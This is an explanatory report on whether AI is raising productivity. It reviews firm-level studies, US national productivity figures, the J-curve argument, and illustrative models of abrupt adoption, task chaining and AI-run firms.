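McElheran and colleagues found other signs of disruption inside the plants: AI increased stocks of half-finished goods and the number of robots, and reduced the number of workers. They conclude that the loss is "not just mismeasurement". This evidence points more to disruption than to hidden productivity gains, although Imas cites the study as a sign that investment in AI may be masking such gains. However, the evidence, including the finding about abandoned practices, depends on the same survey question about expertise as the 44 percent estimate, so it shares that estimate's weaknesses.

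One result suggests that the loss to a whole firm could be smaller than the loss at the plant that adopts AI. When other plants in the same firm used AI, a plant's output per worker rose by an estimated 40 percent. This figure is also suspiciously large, but one plant could plausibly make the mistakes while others copy what works.

### Gains at companies that hire AI staff

*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) studies listed US companies over 15 years and measures their investment in AI by the share of employees with AI skills, from older machine learning to generative AI and agents. Companies that increased this share more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not in the previous decade.

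Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, reports that firms whose share of AI staff rose by one standard deviation more than other firms' had 7.5 percentage points more total factor productivity growth between 2018 and 2024, and 6.2 points more growth in sales per worker. Both differences come to roughly one point a year, which is a lot for a large company.

Babina and colleagues trace the gains to organisation capital, the firm-specific know-how that people acquire by doing the work. They measured it by using workers' job descriptions to identify which jobs build this know-how. For example, an employee might turn a company's private know-how into a system that colleagues can use, or redesign how the company handles orders. An employee who only uses AI to finish current orders faster does not add to the firm's know-how.

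By this measure, 58 percent of AI jobs build organisation capital, compared with 31 percent of other jobs. The share among AI jobs rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two-thirds in 2024, while the share among other jobs stayed at around a third. The productivity gains came mainly from the AI jobs that build organisation capital.

Using job descriptions is more direct than estimating hidden assets from share prices, since it doesn't depend on investors' moods. But a job description only shows what an employer wanted someone to do. A company can hire people to build a shared system that nobody ends up using. Some of the rise since 2010 could also come from employers describing the same work in grander terms.

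The study's evidence on cause is also weaker than its clear result suggests, because companies that are doing well can afford to hire AI specialists. The researchers found that earlier productivity trends, acquisitions, offshoring and pandemic shocks did not account for the result, but as with the cotton mills, better management could still explain part of the gain.

In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina explains that the gains also built up gradually over several years. That delay does not necessarily mean productivity dipped first, because these companies could have waited years for a benefit without ever becoming less productive.

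### The loss at US banks

Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, estimates that generative AI cut US banks' return on equity by 4.28 percentage points. Return on equity is a bank's profit divided by the money its shareholders have in it. The sample average was about 10.8 percent, so this would be a fall of roughly two-fifths. The estimated loss was 5.2 points at smaller banks and 1.3 at the largest.

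The study compares banks that adopted AI with a weighted mix of banks that did not, chosen to match the adopters' earlier results. The approach is sensible, but the data are too thin for it. Although the study began with 809 institutions, the main estimate compares only 10 adopters with 36 other banks. Six of the 10 adopters were smaller banks, so one or two bad years among them could change the result a lot.

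Kikuchi counted a bank as an adopter once its financial reports from 2023 onwards used certain terms. These included "ChatGPT" and "large language model", but also "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor". A bank could therefore count as an adopter without using generative AI, and one that used it but didn't mention it in its reports could end up in the comparison group.

The timing is a bigger problem, because Kikuchi's quarter-by-quarter results show that adopters' returns fell before they first mentioned AI and improved afterwards. He suggests that the banks were already paying to prepare for it. But banks might also start talking about AI after a bad year to show investors that they have a plan. Several regional US banks failed in the spring of 2023, just as the study's adoption period began, so profits could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI.

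The study is poor evidence that generative AI made banks less productive. Even if profit did fall, that would not prove that productivity fell. A bank that spends heavily on software and consultants earns less that year even when its staff serve just as many customers.

### Other recent adopters

Small online shops did much better. In 2024 a large Chinese shopping platform built generative AI into the software that sellers use to run their businesses. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared sellers who used it with similar sellers who did not, before and after adoption. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, AI raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent. Sellers also spent less staff time on each order, which suggests they became more productive as well as bigger.

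Sellers chose whether to use the AI, and one about to launch new products might have adopted it for that reason. The researchers used a second method to address this and got similar results. The platform had also done most of the difficult work by building the tools and supplying the data. The sellers got AI that fitted their existing software, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen at a manufacturer that has to connect a new system to 30-year-old machines.

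The gain of about 4 percent at European firms, mentioned earlier, is harder to reconcile with the US factory results. The study covers 2019 to 2024, and employment did not fall. To avoid comparing better firms with worse ones, the researchers used AI adoption at similar US firms to predict adoption in Europe. This helps only if the US firms and their European counterparts shared no other advantage, such as being in a fast-growing industry.

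The two studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. The European study measured output per worker. In the simplest comparison of US plants, AI made no clear difference to output per worker, and the loss appeared only after counting the extra equipment. The European sample also includes many firms outside manufacturing.

Large US companies show what looks like a J-curve in profitability. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that companies in the early stages of using AI were 1 to 3 percent less profitable than those without it, while companies that used it deeply were about 6 percent more profitable. But the early and deep users were mostly different companies. Technology firms made up two-thirds of the most advanced adopters in 2025, and they may have been more profitable for reasons other than AI. The study found no significant link between AI and revenue per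 employee.

Most executives have noticed neither a fall nor a rise in productivity from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives might well miss a productivity change of 1 or 2 percent, but they would probably notice a fall of 44 percent.

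Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, got more positive answers from nearly 750 US executives, who reported the largest gains in finance and highly skilled services. Those answers are hard to reconcile with a heavy loss at banks, though executives who have just paid for AI have a motive to believe it works.

### Do the findings conflict?

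The findings of the two main US studies are closer than their headlines suggest. In one, manufacturers with more AI lost a little productivity between 2012 and 2017. In the other, Babina and colleagues found no productivity gain from AI at listed companies over roughly the same period. Both studies found that companies that had invested in AI later grew faster, although the effect was much larger at the listed companies.

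The change may have come because firms needed several years to learn how to use AI, as the idea of a costly transition predicts, or because AI itself became much better and began to raise productivity for everyone around the same time. The gradual gains that Babina describes fit the first explanation, but AI was also improving throughout those years. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare firms that adopted AI at different times. Better technology would be the more likely explanation if firms that started in 2024 gained at once, while losses in their first few years would suggest that the delay had more to do with reorganising.

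The effect also depends on the type of firm, and the two studies are consistent on this. Old factories seem to have lost the most because they had useful routines to disrupt, and Babina found the largest gains at companies that started with the least organisation capital. A firm with few good routines has less to disrupt and more room to build new ones, which would also help explain why young manufacturers gained from the start.

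The results for factories may be a poor guide to language models. An industrial system often has to be trained on a plant's own data, and a bad decision can stop the production line. Language models are already trained, and employees can delete a bad draft. We should therefore expect a smaller early loss when a firm gives its staff a chatbot, but probably also a smaller gain, since little else about the firm has to change.

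Agents could be more like industrial AI, because they act inside the systems that a firm depends on and give other people more to check. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied coding assistants and agents at 718 firms. Both made coding more productive, but not all of the gain reached the firms' finished output. With agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed changes. The extra checking reduced these firms' gain but didn't turn it into a loss. A firm that lets agents run its billing or purchasing could still lose productivity at first, especially if it drops routines that its staff relied on to catch mistakes.

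## Does AI show up in national productivity figures yet?

US output per hour is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but AI probably explains only a small part of the improvement. Growth began to pick up before firms had generative AI, and much of the rest comes from heavy investment. Weak effects so far don't prove that AI will disappoint, because they would also appear early in a J-curve.

### The latest figures

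In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour at US nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output rose while hours worked stayed the same. But quarterly figures are noisy. The Bureau's preliminary estimate was 3.6 percent, which it later raised mainly because newer data showed more output.

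Growth over the whole year to the third quarter is a better guide, and it was 2.4 percent. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, so recent growth looks strong mainly because the 2010s were so weak. Manufacturing productivity has grown only 0.3 percent a year since 2019 and fell slightly over the past year.

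### The claim that the payoff has begun

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible. According to Imas's summary, his argument started with statisticians lowering their estimate of job growth by about 403,000, while the economy was still growing 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025. If fewer people had produced that output, output per worker must have been higher.

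Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He suggested that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". He noted that most businesses still used AI for narrow tasks such as translation, but that a few power users were finishing weeks of work in hours by having agents handle whole projects.

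The economist Jason Furman had been sceptical, but agreed in March 2026 that AI might be contributing to higher productivity. By then productivity was 2.2 percent above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, before the pandemic.

The case has some weak points. The employment revision was only about a quarter of 1 percent of US jobs, so it could not have changed productivity growth by much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual growth figure for 2025, 2.2 percent, is also lower than Brynjolfsson's, although it covers a slightly different part of the economy. Less than half of that growth came from TFP.

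The idea that firms are now harvesting delayed returns on assets they built earlier is also hard to reconcile with the J-curve formula. Measured growth overtakes true growth only when investment grows more slowly than the capital stock, and spending on AI is still surging. If firms' uncounted investment is surging too, official figures should currently understate growth. Any improvement they show would then be real, as in the late 1990s. That would be good news about AI, but not evidence that the harvest had started.

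### How much of the pickup came before AI?

Carollo and colleagues found only small effects from AI so far and judged that the rise in productivity growth mostly came before the current wave of AI. They do expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover the strong third quarter.

Business productivity grew 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, according to San Francisco Fed research covered in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). Combining that with the official average since 2019 implies growth of about 1.9 percent a year between the end of 2019 and early 2023. Growth had therefore already made about 0.4 points of its rise from 1.5 to 2.5 percent in a period that ended just as ChatGPT came out, though the pandemic makes those years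 hard to interpret.

The same research splits recent growth by source. More capital and heavier use of workers and equipment supplied 1.3 of the 2.5 points, nearly double their contribution from 2005 to 2022. Total growth in that earlier period was 1.5 percent, so the contribution of everything else rose from about 0.8 to 1.2 points. AI and every other improvement in how firms work therefore account for roughly 0.4 points of the increase in annual growth. That would add up to 4 percent over a decade, but it is much less than readers might infer from the headline figures.

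The gains are also uneven across industries. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. A small set of industries accounted for most of the national pickup, according to a Kansas City Fed analysis reported in Lichtenberg's *Fed study* (2026).

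We would expect AI's effects to appear first in the productivity figures for information businesses, because they were early users. But some of these businesses also sell AI. Carollo and colleagues point out that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. An AI company with fast-growing sales and few employees raises the industry's productivity even if its customers gain nothing.

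### Building data centres is not the same as using AI

AI can raise GDP before it helps anyone work faster, because companies spend so much on data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that this investment will average about 3.6 percent of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways or electrification took during their investment booms.

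Growth in data-centre spending has so far had a surprisingly small effect on US GDP. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with a simulated one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

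Imports explain most of the gap. If a company buys $100 million of servers from abroad, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract $100 million for imports, so GDP doesn't change. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes on imports, including nearly 90 percent of the spending on computers. The share is lower for construction, which is mostly domestic. The Fed also responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housing.

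Rising AI share prices have added to demand by making shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Including the stock market boom doubles the total effect on GDP to about 0.6 percent. Unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower.

These estimates are for output, not output per hour. If unemployment fell by 0.3 points, employment probably rose by about 0.3 percent, so output per worker rose by at most another 0.3 percent. This one-off gain was spread over roughly two years, during which overall productivity grew by nearly 5 percent. The demand created by the AI boom therefore explains little of the productivity growth.

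Furman deliberately leaves out two other effects. Finished data centres are capital, so they can raise output per hour, as a second oven does for a bakery. People who use AI may also get more done. Furman thinks this second effect is beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He is more guarded than he was in March, but still believes there is a small gain. The estimates come from a single model, which Furman says is not definitive.

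### Many users, but little heavy use

One reason the effect is small is that most people still use AI lightly. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures that *Fortune* published in December 2026. The share is above 60 percent in computing and publishing. Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026 found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day.

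Other surveys give much higher figures because they ask different questions of different firms. *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, in World Commerce Review, reports that McKinsey found 88 percent of the mostly large companies it surveyed had used AI in at least one part of the business. In the Census survey, only about 30 percent of businesses with more than 250 employees reported using it. McKinsey's figures can count a company as an adopter if one team is trying a chatbot, so we can infer little about a company's productivity from its inclusion.

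The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* measured more directly how far AI use had spread inside firms. Among businesses in the bank's part of the Midwest and South, 34 percent had a small share of employees using AI regularly, and another 25 percent were still testing it. McKinsey's 2026 survey found that 37 percent of companies saw some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

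In a 2024 US survey that Imas reviews, workers who used AI reported that it saved them 5 to 6 percent of their working hours, or about 1.4 percent of hours across all workers. St. Louis Fed researchers estimated from such reports that generative AI had raised productivity by about 1.1 percent between 2022 and late 2024. That would be about half a point a year, the most AI could have contributed according to the San Francisco Fed's figures.

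The true effect is probably smaller, because people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. The experienced programmers who took 19 percent longer with AI in early 2025 believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. People can also spend the time they save on a longer break instead of doing more work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' survey answers to official records and found essentially no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours by the end of 2024, ruling out average effects larger than 2 percent. At the low end of estimates, the Penn Wharton Budget Model put AI's contribution to US TFP growth in 2025 at 0.01 percentage points.

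AI has made the clearest difference in software engineering, and *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what that could be worth to the whole economy. Even a large gain among programmers can be hard to see in national figures because programmers account for a small share of business costs. If that share is 1.5 percent, the 26 percent gain from the three developer trials would raise the economy's productivity by about 0.4 percent, and the 46 percent gain at the software company would raise it by about 0.7 percent. Spread over three years, that is between 0.1 and 0.25 percentage points a year.

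This calculation treats every extra pull request as equally valuable, which overstates the gain. It also leaves out what other people can do with the new software, which could matter far more. A hospital with a better booking system might treat more patients, but only after somebody has built the system and staff have learned to use it.

### What executives tell investors

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) examines how companies discuss AI on earnings calls, where executives present results to investors. Economists used a language model to sort statements about productivity in about 490,000 transcripts from 2000 to 2025. AI featured in 1.5 percent of these statements at the end of 2022 and 15.6 percent three years later, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*.

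About 95 percent of the AI statements were about gains that executives expected, compared with 74 percent of other statements about productivity. Lichtenberg reports that the AI figure had held steady since 2023. If the payoff had been arriving by the end of 2025, we would expect executives to have started claiming gains they had already made.

Companies that speak positively about AI may at least believe what they tell investors, since they have also increased their investment and research spending. The St. Louis Fed economists had not found this link in 2024. But a related San Francisco Fed study found that much of the increase came from the largest technology firms, which are building AI infrastructure. Their spending is poor evidence that ordinary companies are reorganising.

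Serdar Ozkan of the St. Louis Fed suggests that some gains from AI are hidden because AI lowers the price of what it produces. If anyone can produce an advertisement in a minute, advertisements are worth less. This can explain why a firm's revenue doesn't rise, but it needn't hide the gain from national statistics. If the price of advertisements halves and the price index records the fall, the same revenue counts as twice the output. The gain disappears only if the index misses the price fall, or if the extra advertisements are worth very little.

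### Could a J-curve explain any result?

The most serious problem with using a J-curve to explain these figures is that it seems to fit any outcome. Weak productivity growth can be taken as evidence that firms are still building hidden assets, and rising growth as evidence that those assets have begun to increase output. San Francisco Fed researchers wrote that an AI boom might "only become clear in retrospect", according to Fortune (2026). This was true of computers in the mid-1990s, but people could say the same about a technology that never raises productivity.

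National figures alone can't tell us whether AI is raising productivity. Under the formula above, measured growth can dip and recover even if a technology adds nothing to true TFP. But the J-curve requires a lot of hidden investment, and we can ask whether that amount is believable.

If firms' uncounted investment in AI is growing 20 percentage points a year faster than the capital stock, it would have to equal 2.5 percent of output for official figures to understate TFP growth by half a percentage point (0.025 × 0.20 = 0.005). That is about $840 billion a year, as much as Furman estimates the US spends on data centres and their equipment. It is equivalent to one worker in forty spending all their working time writing procedures, organising data and training colleagues for AI.

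Mismeasurement could be hiding some of AI's effect, but a large amount of hidden investment seems doubtful when only 16 percent of employees use AI every day. Applying the multiplier of 10 for computers to all data-centre spending would imply hidden investment of more than a fifth of output, which is not believable. Slow adoption and light use are simpler explanations for most of AI's absence from the productivity figures.

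Evidence from inside firms and industries is better at separating a late payoff from a weak technology:

| If the payoff is merely late | If AI does little | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains grow with years of use | Gains stay small however long firms use AI | Partly there: gains built up over several years at listed US companies, but AI also improved |
| Firms build more uncounted assets, and the assets last | Firms spend little on reorganising, or abandon what they build | Partly there: a growing share of AI jobs build know-how, but nobody has measured how long it lasts |
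| Firms that reorganise gain more than firms that only buy AI | Reorganising around AI makes no difference | There for startups in a randomised trial, weak for large firms |
| Executives move from promises to results | Promises continue or fade | Not there by the end of 2025 |
| Productivity speeds up in industries that use AI | It speeds up only in those that sell AI | Unclear: gains are strongest in information, which does both |

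The third test is the most convincing because of the randomised trial. Babina and colleagues' evidence on know-how shows that companies are hiring people to build the right kind of assets, but it doesn't show whether those assets are worth their cost.

The US factory data offer little encouragement on the first test, since adopters had recovered only a small part of their early productivity loss after four years. If firms that redesigned their work in 2024 and 2025 were still no more productive than similar firms several years later, it would be hard to continue to attribute the missing gains to a delay.

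AI could also be useful but raise productivity growth only temporarily. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish general-purpose technologies from innovations that raise productivity growth only until everyone has them. An assistant that saves every office worker two hours a week would be one of these innovations if nobody built anything further on it. Both kinds raise growth during adoption, so they are hard to tell apart while only a quarter of US businesses use AI.

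## How could steady AI progress have a sudden economic effect?

AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, but a larger effect could come suddenly, meaning that output growth could rise sharply within a few years while AI keeps improving steadily.

Barriers to adoption can make economic change more abrupt, although people usually treat them as a reason to expect gradual change. If a barrier holds back many firms for years and then stops mattering for all of them at about the same time, the economy gets a long delay followed by a surge. In a survey of the debate, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an "alarmed" camp, which expects AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly a decade, and a "patient" camp, which expects the change to take several decades or longer. The camps disagree partly about how much barriers matter.

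### When should a firm redesign its work?

A simple model shows how this could happen. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates.

Each firm produces output worth 1,000 a year. It can redesign its workflow around AI once, at a cost of C, after which AI raises its yearly output by a. The value of a starts at zero and rises by 10 each year as AI steadily improves. A redesigned workflow also works with later AI, so the firm gets those improvements without paying again. The interest rate is 10 percent.

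To decide when to invest, the firm compares redesigning now with redesigning a little later. Each year of delay saves it the interest on the cost, 0.1 × C, but loses it the gain from AI, a. It should therefore wait while a is smaller than the interest and invest as soon as the two are equal:

a = 0.1 × C

If C is 250, the firm invests when a reaches 25, which takes 2.5 years. If all firms are identical, they switch on the same day. Output per firm stays at 1,000 until that day and then jumps to 1,025, although AI is improving no faster than before.

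The jump in output equals the yearly interest on the redesign cost, so a higher cost makes the jump later and larger. If C were 1,000, firms would wait ten years and output would then rise by a tenth.

These firms would profit from redesigning immediately, but they can profit slightly more by waiting. For a firm with a cost of 250, redesigning at the start would bring future gains worth 1,000 in today's money, for a profit of 750. Waiting 2.5 years raises the profit only to about 779. A real firm could easily ignore such a small difference and move earlier because a manager was keen, or later because nobody had time. Timing matters much more to a firm with a cost of 1,000, which would only break even at the start but can earn a profit of about 368 by waiting ten years.

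A fixed cost also favours large changes over small ones. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that adopting AI in an existing organisation is expensive, so a company is more likely to invest if it can automate a whole job and not just one task. AI that can do only part of a job could therefore improve for years without justifying the cost of a redesign.

### When does it pay to wait?

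Firms have different costs, which can make adoption gradual. If costs range from 100 to 1,000 and stay constant, the firm with the lowest cost redesigns after one year and the one with the highest after ten.

The picture changes if redesign gets cheaper quickly, for example because AI itself can do more of the work. Suppose every firm's cost halves each year. At any moment, the cost is then falling at a yearly rate of 69 percent of its current level. (The rate is higher than 50 percent because the cost it applies to shrinks during the year.) Waiting now saves the firm this fall in cost as well as the interest, so it should invest when:

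a = (0.1 + 0.69) × current C

Firms that started with a cost of 100 now redesign after about 2.0 years, and those that started with 1,000 redesign after about 4.2. Adoption that took nine years at constant costs now takes a little over two. Firms with the lowest costs wait a year longer than before because they expect costs to fall, while those with the highest costs redesign almost six years sooner.

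When costs halve every year, firms with very different costs can adopt AI within a few years of each other. A tenfold difference in cost is only about 3.3 halvings, so the firm with the highest cost would need about 3.3 more years to reach the price that the lowest-cost firm paid. It waits only 2.2 more years, because AI is worth more by then and justifies a higher price.

The table shows the average yearly gain per firm. The last two columns are based on the assumption that firms' starting costs are spread evenly between 100 and 1,000.

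| Year | Gain available from AI | All costs are 250 | Costs of 100–1,000, constant | Costs of 100–1,000, halving yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 13 | 31 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 22 | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 33 | 60 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If costs keep halving, AI adds nothing to growth in the second year, about 2.4 percentage points in the fourth and 1.8 in the fifth. Its contribution then settles at about one percentage point a year, because every firm has redesigned and output grows only as AI improves.

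A sudden effect also depends on why the cost of redesign falls. In the model, it drops by three-quarters over two years in which nobody redesigns anything. That could happen if better AI makes redesign cheaper. But if costs fall because others learn from early adopters' mistakes, everyone waiting would keep them high.

A redesigned workflow benefits from every later version of AI, so improvement alone doesn't give these firms a reason to wait. Suppose instead that a redesign works only with the AI available at the time and that a firm can do it only once. Waiting another year then raises the firm's yearly gain by 10 permanently, which is worth 100 at an interest rate of 10 percent. A firm with a cost of 250 waits until the yearly gain, a, reaches 25 + 100 = 125, so it redesigns after 12.5 years instead of 2.5, and its output jumps by an eighth.

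Real redesigns fall between these cases. A rule about which claims need a second opinion could stay useful through several generations of AI, while software written to work around one model's mistakes could be useless within a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that firms may skip much of the work of integrating intermediate systems because better ones will soon be easier to use.

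Fear of picking the wrong version delays each firm's adoption and enlarges its eventual jump, but does not lead firms to adopt at the same time. With constant costs of 100 to 1,000, firms whose redesigns work only with current AI would still adopt over nine years, from year 11 to year 20. An economy-wide surge requires rapidly falling costs or something else that affects everyone at once.

### The last human steps

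Output can also accelerate without any fixed cost if people have to do whatever AI can't. Suppose a job has ten one-hour steps and AI takes over one more step every year at negligible cost. In the first year, the job shrinks from ten hours to nine, and output per hour rises 11 percent. In the fifth year, it shrinks from six hours to five, and output per hour rises 20 percent. In the ninth year, it shrinks from two hours to one, and output per hour doubles.

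The early steps might bring even less because doing one task often makes people better at related ones, as the economist Philip Trammell points out in *Workflows and Automation*. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes his example of a programmer who uses AI to write code but still has to debug it. Suppose writing and debugging used to take four hours each. If debugging takes twice as long when the programmer didn't write the code, it takes eight hours and the programmer has saved no time. If AI learns to debug as well, the programmer saves all eight hours.

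In Trammell's model, people may keep doing some tasks that AI could do, because the practice helps them with their other tasks. When tasks are linked this way, automating the first few adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more. He also suggests that if machines learn from one another's experience, automating two jobs could have more than twice the effect of automating one.

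The acceleration stops early if some steps stay human. If two of the ten hours always need a person, output per hour can rise at most fivefold, and growth ends once AI takes over the eighth step. In science, this limit could vary by field. Ben Jones and co-authors estimate that if AI did all the research work that requires no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*. By the same arithmetic, we would expect a three- or fourfold gain if a quarter to a third of the work stayed physical.

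### Chains of steps without a human check

A person who has to check every step stays involved in all of them, even those AI does well. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a company lets AI perform several adjacent steps, which they call a chain, and has someone check only the final result.

One example is a data scientist who finds data, analyses it and drafts a report. The data scientist could check the AI's work after every step, or ask for a finished report and check only that. In the theory, checking takes the same time however long the chain of steps is. The only drawback of adding a step is therefore a greater risk that something goes wrong. If the result is bad, the AI has to start the whole chain again.

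Reliability is very valuable because it can make checking only the final result faster than checking every step. Suppose a job has five steps, each check takes an hour, and AI gets each step right half the time. Checking every step takes ten hours on average, because each step needs two attempts. Checking only the final result, and redoing the whole job after each failure, takes 32 hours on average, because AI gets all five steps right only once in 32 attempts. If AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time, checking every step takes 5.6 hours on average and checking only the final result takes 1.7.

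Chains can also lead companies to give AI a step that a person would do better. Handing that step to a person breaks the chain and adds another check, so if AI is good enough at it, the company saves money by leaving the person out.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps. The first is short but needs a skilled worker and is hard for AI. The second is long, needs less skill and is easy for AI. Without AI, the two steps cost 18. The table shows the lowest possible cost as AI becomes more reliable, where reliability is the chance that AI completes a step of standard difficulty.

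| Reliability | Cheapest arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | People do both steps | 18 |
| 0.67 | AI does the easy step, with a check | 13.0 |
| 0.77 | About to switch | 12.5 |
| 0.87 | AI does both steps, with one check at the end | 5.3 |
| 1 | AI does both steps, with one check at the end | 2 |

Raising reliability from 0.67 to 0.77 cuts the cost by about 4 percent, but raising it from 0.77 to 0.87 cuts the cost by more than half.

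The company switches at 0.77 because both arrangements cost the same there. Who does the work changes abruptly at that point, but the cost doesn't jump, and it starts to fall steeply only afterwards. A jump in output would need something extra, such as a fixed cost of reorganising. The company would then keep its old arrangement beyond 0.77 until the new one saved enough to cover the cost of switching, and would gain the whole difference at once.

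Demirer and colleagues present their theory as an explanation of the productivity J-curve. It explains why gains might be small at first and large later. This pattern differs from the J-curve described earlier because productivity need not dip, and the slow start does not come from assets that statisticians fail to count.

The theory also predicts that AI should be more useful when the steps it does well are next to each other. Suppose a job has ten steps, and each takes five hours to do by hand or one hour to check if AI does it. AI does half of them perfectly and almost always fails at the rest, so a person does those by hand. If the two kinds of step alternate, the job takes 30 hours, because each of the five steps AI does well needs its own check. If those five steps are next to each other, a single one-hour check covers them all and the job takes 26 hours.

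To test this, Demirer and colleagues combined lists of the steps in many workflows with ratings of what AI can do and data on what people use Anthropic's AI for. The steps that AI performs were next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. AI was also more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it did the neighbouring ones. It did a smaller share of the work in workflows where the steps suited to it were scattered. The researchers had to use a language model to order the steps in occupations, but they found similar patterns in business processes that practitioners had documented in sequence.

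This is good evidence that the order of work affects how people use AI, but it doesn't show that productivity accelerates once AI passes a certain reliability, because the data measure use, not output. The weakest assumption is that a long chain is no harder to check than a short one. Chen and Stratton found that code reviews took longer when firms used agents. A reviewer who sees only a finished report may also struggle to spot a mistake in data the AI collected three steps earlier. If checking time grows with the length of the chain, the gains from longer chains shrink.

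### Competence and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Google DeepMind researchers Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) move from single workflows to whole firms, and ask when firms made up mostly or entirely of AI would replace firms of people. They separate competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, which is how well workers or AI agents work together. More competence makes a firm more productive at any size. Better coordination lets it grow larger before meetings, lost information and conflicting aims outweigh the benefits of dividing up the work.

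AI competence alone may change less than people expect, because people can combine their strengths. In the paper's example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. The weaker skill limits each person's overall competence to 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. So when AI matches the average person working alone, all 14 people in the example keep their jobs, although the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 because AI makes their output cheaper.

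In the paper's theory, whether AI displaces people gradually depends mainly on whether they work in the same firms as AI or in separate ones. EconoTimes summarises the theory more simply as two thresholds, with gradual change from better task skills and potentially abrupt change from better coordination.

In the gradual case, a firm employs both people and AI. As the AI's task skills rise from 3.0 to 3.3, the firm steadily cuts its specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to zero. In the sudden case, people and AI work in separate firms. The AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination slowly rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep working until coordination reaches about 0.85. At that point, AI firms become cheaper than human firms even if the people accept the lowest wage they would work for, and all the specialists lose their jobs. Better task skills can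 cause the same kind of collapse if people and AI work in separate firms.

The sudden loss of jobs would be a shock to workers, but it might barely raise GDP. At the moment of the switch, human firms and AI firms can produce at the same cost, so customers have no reason to buy much more than they did the day before.

The theory's sharpest threshold is a coordination score of 1. Every firm below that score has a best size, which in the example is 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1, but once the score exceeds 1, a larger firm always produces more per agent than a smaller one. The next table applies the example's formulas to firms with a competence of 1.

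| AI coordination | Best firm size | Output per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1.01 | No limit | 6.6 with a million agents |

Firm size grows enormously as coordination approaches 1, but output per agent rises much less. Raising coordination from 0.99 to 1.01 increases output per agent by about a fifth, and only if the firm has a million agents. Crossing the threshold would therefore affect who dominates a market more than how fast the economy grows. Output per agent would multiply only if coordination went well beyond 1 in a very large market.

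Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. They expect regulation, limited capacity, rigid supply contracts and competition between AI providers to prevent one giant firm from taking over. Their sharpest results also assume an unlimited market, and they do not show that the same jump would occur in a finite one.

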